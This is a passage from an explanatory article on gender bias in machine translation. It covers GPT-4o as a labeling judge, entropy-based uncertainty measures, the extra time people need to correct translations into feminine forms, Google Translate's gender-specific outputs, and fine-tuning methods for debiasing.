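Labeling thousands of translations by hand is slow, so testers often ask a language model to do it. Hackenbuchner and colleagues checked GPT-4o's labels against their own using Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance.

| Translations by | Greek | German | Spanish | Dutch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepL | 0.85 | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.14 |
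| Google Translate | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.80 | 0.16 |
| GPT-4o | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.68 | 0.18 |
| EuroLLM | 0.36 | 0.18 | 0.52 | 0.09 |

GPT-4o labeled most of the Dutch translations masculine, while the researchers had labeled them neutral. A tester who relied on its labels would have reported a strong male default in Dutch and missed the exception. Part of the disagreement is over what counts as neutral, so a model used as a judge needs the same written rules as the human annotators. GPT-4o also rarely used the "error" label, which probably explains its low agreement with the annotators on EuroLLM's faulty translations.

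*Mind the Inclusivity Gap* (2025) found much better results on an easier task. The judge had to mark the words that refer to people and then label the whole translation as gendered or neutral. On 1,000 translations labeled by people, GPT-4o's accuracy was 92%, with a range from 89% for Greek and German to 96% for Spanish. The open model Qwen 2.5 reached 85%. The test did not include Dutch, and accuracy is not directly comparable with kappa.

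A judge that is 92% accurate can still overcount a rare result by a wide margin. Suppose 50 of 1,000 translations are neutral, the other 950 are gendered, and the judge mislabels 8% of each kind. It will correctly label 46 of the neutral translations but call 76 gendered ones neutral. The tester would report 122 neutral translations, more than twice the true number. Hand-checking a sample from each label in each language would reveal the problem.

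### Measuring whether a model is unsure

The tests above use one translation per sentence. Staliūnaitė and colleagues instead had models translate the same sentence many times and measured how much the translations varied, to test their argument that a model should be unsure only when the gender is ambiguous.

The simplest version of the measure uses only the gender of the translated noun. The tester draws 128 random translations and calculates their entropy, a measure of how mixed they are:

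H = −(p × ln p + q × ln q)

Here p is the masculine share and q the feminine share. If all 128 translations are masculine, H is 0. If 64 are masculine and 64 feminine, H is 0.69, the maximum for two options.

This version misses gender marked on other words. In one Russian example, the noun for "courier" was always masculine, but the verb was sometimes feminine. Staliūnaitė and colleagues therefore relied mainly on a second version, in which software rates each translation's similarity to the others from 0 to 1. The tester averages these ratings for each translation, takes the negative logarithm, and averages the results over all translations. More varied translations give a higher H.

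Finally, the tester compares H for sentences that state the gender with H for those that do not:

ΔH = (H stated − H ambiguous) ÷ average of the two

A negative ΔH is good because it means the model's output is more uncertain for ambiguous sentences than for unambiguous ones. For a Spanish sentence about a mechanic, the translation model OPUS-MT had an H of 0.75 with "he", 1.64 with "she" and 0.74 with "they". The average for "he" and "she" is about 1.20, so ΔH is 0.47, which is a bad result. The model produced only masculine forms for "they" but mixed masculine and feminine forms for "she", even though that pronoun states the gender.

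The table gives ΔH for English sentences from WinoMT, recalculated from the average H values in the study.

| Model | Spanish | French | Ukrainian | Russian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPUS-MT | 0.09 | 0.22 | −0.10 | −0.07 |
| M2M100 | 0.21 | 0.15 | −0.11 | −0.22 |
| Tower+ | −0.09 | −0.24 | −0.16 | −0.14 |

(The paper gives larger negative values for Tower+, such as −0.74 for French, but these match the simple difference in H without the division.)

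In all four languages, Tower+, the most accurate of the three models, had higher uncertainty on sentences that left the gender ambiguous than on sentences that stated it. The two older models showed this difference only in Ukrainian and Russian, even though they translated stated gender correctly more often in Spanish and French.

To check the similarity-based approach, the researchers compared how unexpected the correct and incorrect genders were for the model in sentences where the gender is clear. On WinoMT, this measure closely tracked ordinary gender accuracy (correlation −0.84; negative is the expected direction), but the version based only on the noun's gender did not. On a second dataset, without built-in job stereotypes, neither version correlated significantly with accuracy.

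The similarity measure also picks up differences in wording unrelated to gender. When the mechanic sentence with "they" was translated into Spanish, OPUS-MT's H was 0.74 even though every translation was masculine. This can hide a serious fault. After the researchers modified OPUS-MT to reduce bias, all its Ukrainian translations for "they" used the feminine. The researchers write that this registers as increased bias on their measure, but the published H values for the sentence give a ΔH of about 0.08 before the change and −0.11 after it, which counts as an improvement. H fell for "they", but it fell further for "he" and "she".

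Even without this problem, ΔH only measures whether uncertainty rises, not whether the model is close to an even split. Suppose a model writes the correct gender in 99% of samples when the sentence states it, and the masculine in 89% of samples when it does not. H, computed from the noun's gender alone, rises from 0.06 to 0.35, so the model passes easily even though it still writes about eight masculine forms for every feminine one. Testers using this method should also report the masculine share for ambiguous sentences.

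## Correcting gendered translations and measuring their cost to users

If Google Translate uses "el doctor" for a woman, someone has to notice and fix it. In a 2024 experiment, people took about twice as long to correct its output for a woman as for a man. Developers can prevent some of this work by offering both masculine and feminine forms, retraining the model or giving it information about who the text describes. Each method misses some cases, and retraining can make other translations worse.

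### Timing people as they correct translations

The 88 participants in *What the Harm?*, 74 professional translators and 14 Italian high-school students, corrected Google Translate's Italian, Spanish or German versions of English sentences from Wikipedia biographies and TED talks. Each set had 250 sentences, and every sentence needed two corrected versions, one about a woman and one about a man.

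Each person corrected equal numbers of feminine and masculine versions, but never both versions of the same sentence, because the second would have gone faster. The researchers varied which came first, asked for only essential fixes, and did not tell participants the study's purpose.

| Set of 250 sentences | Time, feminine | Time, masculine | Edits per 100 words, feminine | Edits per 100 words, masculine |
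|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italian, gender stated | 2 h 58 min | 2 h 11 min | 8.2 | 5.2 |
| Italian, speakers describing themselves | 2 h 33 min | 1 h 27 min | 8.1 | 3.2 |
| Italian, gender not stated | 2 h 38 min | 57 min | 16.5 | 5.5 |
| Spanish, gender not stated | 2 h 13 min | 1 h 13 min | 14.9 | 5.8 |
| German, gender not stated | 2 h 12 min | 30 min | 15.6 | 2.5 |
| Italian, gender not stated (students) | 2 h 8 min | 29 min | 13.2 | 1.8 |
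| Average | 2 h 27 min | 1 h 8 min | 12.7 | 4.0 |

Editing a translation into a feminine version took an average of 35 seconds per sentence, compared with 16 for a masculine version. Feminine versions also needed 3.2 times as many edits. (The paper's introduction gives this figure as four times, which does not match its results.) The time gap was smallest where the English stated the person's gender, but feminine versions still took 36% longer.

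On the same Italian sentences, feminine versions took students 98 minutes longer to correct than masculine ones, and took professionals 101 minutes longer. The researchers write that the gap widened when students did the work, but it widened only as a percentage. Students fixed almost nothing except gendered words, so their masculine versions took very little time and a similar gap was a larger percentage of it. This is good evidence that the extra work comes from gender.

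Every sentence in the study mentioned someone whose gender the translation had to express. That is realistic for a biography or a CV, but most documents have fewer such sentences and would show a smaller gap. The participants also knew which gender to look for. Someone who cannot read the target language well may miss the error, and so spend no time correcting it and leave it in the text.

### The price of the extra work

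The researchers estimated what a customer would pay for these corrections, using the average of the three Italian sets that professionals corrected, about 5,600 words. Under one common pricing scheme, a translator who makes fewer than 10 edits per 100 words earns 35% of the full translation rate, and one who makes 10 to 20 earns 40%. At a full rate of €0.09 a word, the feminine version would cost €202.63, 14% more than the masculine version at €177.30.

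This difference depends heavily on where the scheme sets the limit. The feminine versions averaged 10.9 edits per 100 words, just over it. Two of the three sets averaged about 8, so the feminine and masculine versions of those sets would have cost the same if the translator had billed for each set separately.

Other translators charge a flat rate per word, so the customer pays €177.30 either way and the translator does the extra work unpaid. At the recorded speeds, the translator would earn about €116 an hour for the masculine versions and €65 for the feminine ones.

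Automatic bias scores were poor at predicting which sentences would need the extra work. The researchers calculated BLEU, which measures overlap with a human translation, once against a feminine reference and once against a masculine one, and took the difference. This difference had a correlation of −0.19 with the extra edits and −0.18 with the extra time. Both correlations are negative, as expected, but −0.19 accounts for less than 4% of the variation between sentences.

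Even if the scores are a poor guide to single sentences, they could still identify which of two systems leaves women with less to correct. The study tested only Google Translate, so it can't show whether they do.

### Later user studies and medical text

A later user study by Daems, Van Hee and Van Muylem (2026) measured opinions rather than effort. It analyzed responses from 77 people who had watched a Dutch-subtitled scene about a non-binary character. Two versions of the subtitles used pronouns that human translators had chosen. The third followed a machine translation that wrongly rendered the singular "they" as a plural, and viewers found it the least suitable.

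No study seems to have measured how long people take to correct gender errors in translated medical text, or how many misunderstandings such errors cause. *Neural machine translation of clinical text* lists gender errors among the most frequent faults in a sample of translations between English and Spanish. *Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence vs Professionally Translated Discharge Instructions* reports errors that could affect a patient's care in 7% of Spanish sections, whether AI or a professional had translated them. In Somali, the figures were 92% for AI and 13% for professionals. These figures cover errors of every kind, so they do not show how much harm comes from getting a patient's gender wrong.

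### Offering both forms

A user who sees a feminine and a masculine version can pick the right one without editing anything. Google Translate introduced this in December 2018 for single words from English into French, Italian, Portuguese and Spanish, and for sentences from Turkish into English. Johnson (2018), in *Providing Gender-Specific Translations in Google Translate*, describes how it handled the sentences:

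1. A classifier decided whether the Turkish sentence left the person's gender open, as about 10% of Turkish queries did.
2. The translation model produced a feminine and a masculine version. A marker at the start of the sentence told it which gender to use, and it complied 99% of the time.
3. A final check compared the two versions and rejected them if they differed in anything except gender. If one had "really" and the other "actually", the user saw only the default translation.

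The last step prevented the system from showing mismatched pairs, but it was so strict that the system offered both forms for only about 60% of eligible queries.

In 2020, Google replaced this method for Turkish. The new system translates the sentence once, and if the result has a gender that the source lacks, a second model rewrites it in the other gender. Both versions therefore come from the same translation. To train the second model, Google's engineers swapped the gendered pronouns in a large collection of English sentences. Where a swap had two possible results, as when "her" could become "him" or "his", a language model chose the more natural one.

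Johnson (2020), in *A Scalable Approach to Reducing Gender Bias in Google Translate*, measures improvement as the relative reduction in how often the system picks a gender that the source does not justify. A fall from 90% to 45%, for example, is a 50% reduction. For Turkish, the reduction rose from 60% with the old method to 95% with the new one. It was at least 90% for Hungarian, Finnish and Persian. When the system showed two versions, it was right to do so 97% of the time.

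Google translated all four languages into English, where a rewrite mostly changes pronouns. A Spanish rewrite must also change articles, nouns and adjectives, without changing words that refer to someone else. Google also added English-to-Spanish sentences in 2020, but with the older three-step method.

As of June 2026, Google's help page still describes a feature limited to single words in several languages, and short phrases and sentences in fewer. It doesn't help someone with a long document, or someone who receives a single translation through other software, as the participants in *What the Harm?* did. It also offers no non-binary option.

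### Fine-tuning on 388 sentences

Fine-tuning means training a finished model a little further on new examples. In *Reducing Gender Bias in Neural Machine Translation as a Domain Adaptation Problem*, Saunders and Byrne fine-tuned a translation model on just 388 sentences. They put each of 194 jobs into the same template twice, as in "The engineer finished his work" and "The engineer finished her work". Training took minutes on one graphics processor.

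They tested the models on WinoMT, where a pronoun states the person's gender, and used BLEU on ordinary text to check general quality.

| Version of the model | German: gender correct | German: BLEU | Spanish: gender correct | Spanish: BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 60.1% | 42.7 | 49.6% | 27.8 |
| Fine-tuned, stopped early | 78.3% | 40.8 | 68.6% | 26.7 |
| Fine-tuned fully | 85.3% | 36.5 | 72.4% | 25.3 |
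| Fine-tuned with a penalty on forgetting | 74.2% | 42.2 | 67.8% | 27.2 |
| Original wording, gender chosen by the fully fine-tuned model | 81.7% | 42.5 | 68.4% | 27.7 |

When Saunders and Byrne removed every job that appears in WinoMT from the training sentences, accuracy still rose to 71.2% in German and 64.1% in Spanish, so the model had not merely memorized job titles.

But full fine-tuning cost the German model 6 BLEU points. A model that trains only on short sentences of one type loses some of its ability to translate others, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. One remedy is to penalize changes to the weights that matter most for general translation:

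new loss = loss on the 388 sentences + λ × Σ F × (new weight − original weight)²

The sum runs over all the model's weights. F estimates how important each weight was to the original model, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty limited the loss to about half a BLEU point, but it also reduced the gain in gender accuracy.

The last row of the table shows a better compromise. The original model translates the sentence, a program lists the masculine and feminine variants of each word, and the fine-tuned model chooses among them. The fine-tuned model can change only gender, so the rest of the wording stays the same. This method needs no access to the original model, so Saunders and Byrne could also apply it to the 2019 output of commercial services. It raised Google's accuracy in Spanish from 53.1% to 68.9%.

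It worked less well in Hebrew, where accuracy rose from 51.3% to 63.8%. The fully fine-tuned model reached 72.6% on its own. The original Hebrew model had little training data, and choosing a different gender can't help if the right noun is missing from the translation.

A larger set of training sentences helped much less. Saunders and Byrne swapped the gendered words in real English sentences and had the original model translate the results. Training on these new pairs and the original ones raised accuracy by only 4 points in German and lowered it in Hebrew, probably because the translations carried the original model's errors into the new training data.

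After full fine-tuning, the German model did slightly better on feminine forms than on masculine ones, with an F1 gap of −3.2 points. WinoMT scores only stated gender, so it can't show how fine-tuning affected ambiguous sentences. Debiasing can push these too far toward feminine forms, as it did with the OPUS-MT model described earlier, which switched to using only feminine forms for an ambiguous sentence in Ukrainian.

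### Telling the system who is meant

A tag for the speaker's gender improved English-to-French translation in the experiment by Vanmassenhove and colleagues, but the model had to learn the tag in training. A user can get a similar effect by adding a phrase, such as "She said" before "I am happy". According to the survey *Domain Adaptation and Multi-Domain Adaptation for Neural Machine Translation* (2021), such phrases require no change to the model.

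Both methods assign one gender to the whole sentence. If a female doctor speaks to a male nurse, a single label is wrong for one of them. The system may also ignore gender information. The models that Manna and colleagues tested did this when "she" referred to a mechanic.

Fairslator, a plug-in for translation systems, looks for people whose gender the source leaves open, asks the user who is meant, and rewrites the translation to match. It works from English into German, French, Czech and Irish. In *The past and future of Fairslator*, Měchura (2026) calls the current version a proof of concept and plans an open-source replacement in which users accept or reject a ready-made rewrite with one click. This should take less time than the manual corrections in *What the Harm?*, though no one has yet timed it.

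In *Get more context and understand translations more deeply*, Sheets (2026) announced that Google Translate users in the United States and India could see alternative translations and ask follow-up questions about them. The announcement concerns tone and idiom and does not mention gender. A user could presumably ask for a feminine version, but would first have to notice that the translation was masculine.

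### Asking a language model for alternatives

By default, GPT-4o had used the masculine for most people in Greek, German and Spanish. Hackenbuchner and colleagues then prompted it to translate 30 ambiguous sentences and provide "all the possible alternatives in terms of gender".

| Language | Alternatives per sentence | Grammatically correct | Masculine | Feminine | Neutral or inclusive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
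| Greek | 2.4 | 97% | 47% | 50% | 2% |
| German | 3.8 | 89% | 29% | 29% | 17% |
| Spanish | 2.6 | 93% | 43% | 39% | 8% |
| Dutch | 2.7 | 99% | 7% | 36% | 54% |

(The remaining translations were faulty or gave both forms at once.)

The near-equal shares are weak evidence of a large improvement because the prompt almost guarantees them. A model that supplies one masculine and one feminine version of each sentence will score 50% for each, whatever its default. The results do show that GPT-4o could write mostly correct feminine versions when asked. Neutral wording remained rare in Greek and Spanish, but the prompt did not specifically request it.

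The alternatives also give users more to read. German sentences had up to eight, and some differed in wording unrelated to gender. The smaller EuroLLM could not do the task. Its output praised the user for thinking about gender, but the translation was often missing, cut off or in English. Hackenbuchner and colleagues also cite an earlier study in which explicit prompts made results worse. Their own result is encouraging, but it comes from 30 sentences and one usable model from 2024, so it is weak evidence about current models.

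People who correct translations by hand face the same choices. In *The Process of Translating and Culturally Adapting a Digital Elder Abuse Intervention*, two human translators both rendered "nurse" as "enfermera", the stereotypical feminine form. The reviewers considered this biased and chose the masculine generic "enfermeros", a plural that can refer to a mixed group but also means "male nurses".

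### Testing again after a correction

A developer who has applied any of these corrections can check it against the old system as follows:

1. Record the date, service, model and settings, and save every translation. "Google Translate" is no longer specific enough. In September 2026, the Android app in Japan let users switch between a Gemini model and a "classic" one, according to Ishii (2026), in *日本！Gemini統合「Google 翻訳」展開拡大【Android】*.
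2. Translate sentences that state the person's gender, and count correct translations separately for women and men.
3. Translate ambiguous sentences as a separate test, and report the shares of masculine, feminine and neutral forms and of translations that offer both.
4. Reread the masculine translations that were right before the correction and look for new errors.
5. Translate ordinary text, including text that mentions no people, and compare its quality with the old version's.
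6. Time a few people as they correct a sample into the feminine and the masculine.

The fourth step matters because overall accuracy can rise even as errors increase for one group. Suppose a system gets the gender right for 40 of 100 women and 90 of 100 men before a correction, and for 85 women and 65 men after it. Overall accuracy rises from 65% to 75%, but errors about men more than triple, from 10 to 35. If the corrected system also uses the feminine in most ambiguous sentences, the correction has replaced a male default with a female one.

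For the fifth step, testers also need to check the quality score, because automatic scores can favor one gender too. They can do this by scoring pairs of good human translations that differ only in gender, which should get about the same score. *FairQE* (2026) proposes a way to reduce this bias.

Testers need to repeat the whole test after every model update, and services update often. Google began rolling out a new model for live speech translation on December 2, 2026, according to GeekRadar's *Google Translate starts speaking sooner* (2026). If the tester uses the same sentences each time, the most informative comparison is between the number that improved and the number that got worse. If 20 improved and 8 got worse, a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 4% of the time.
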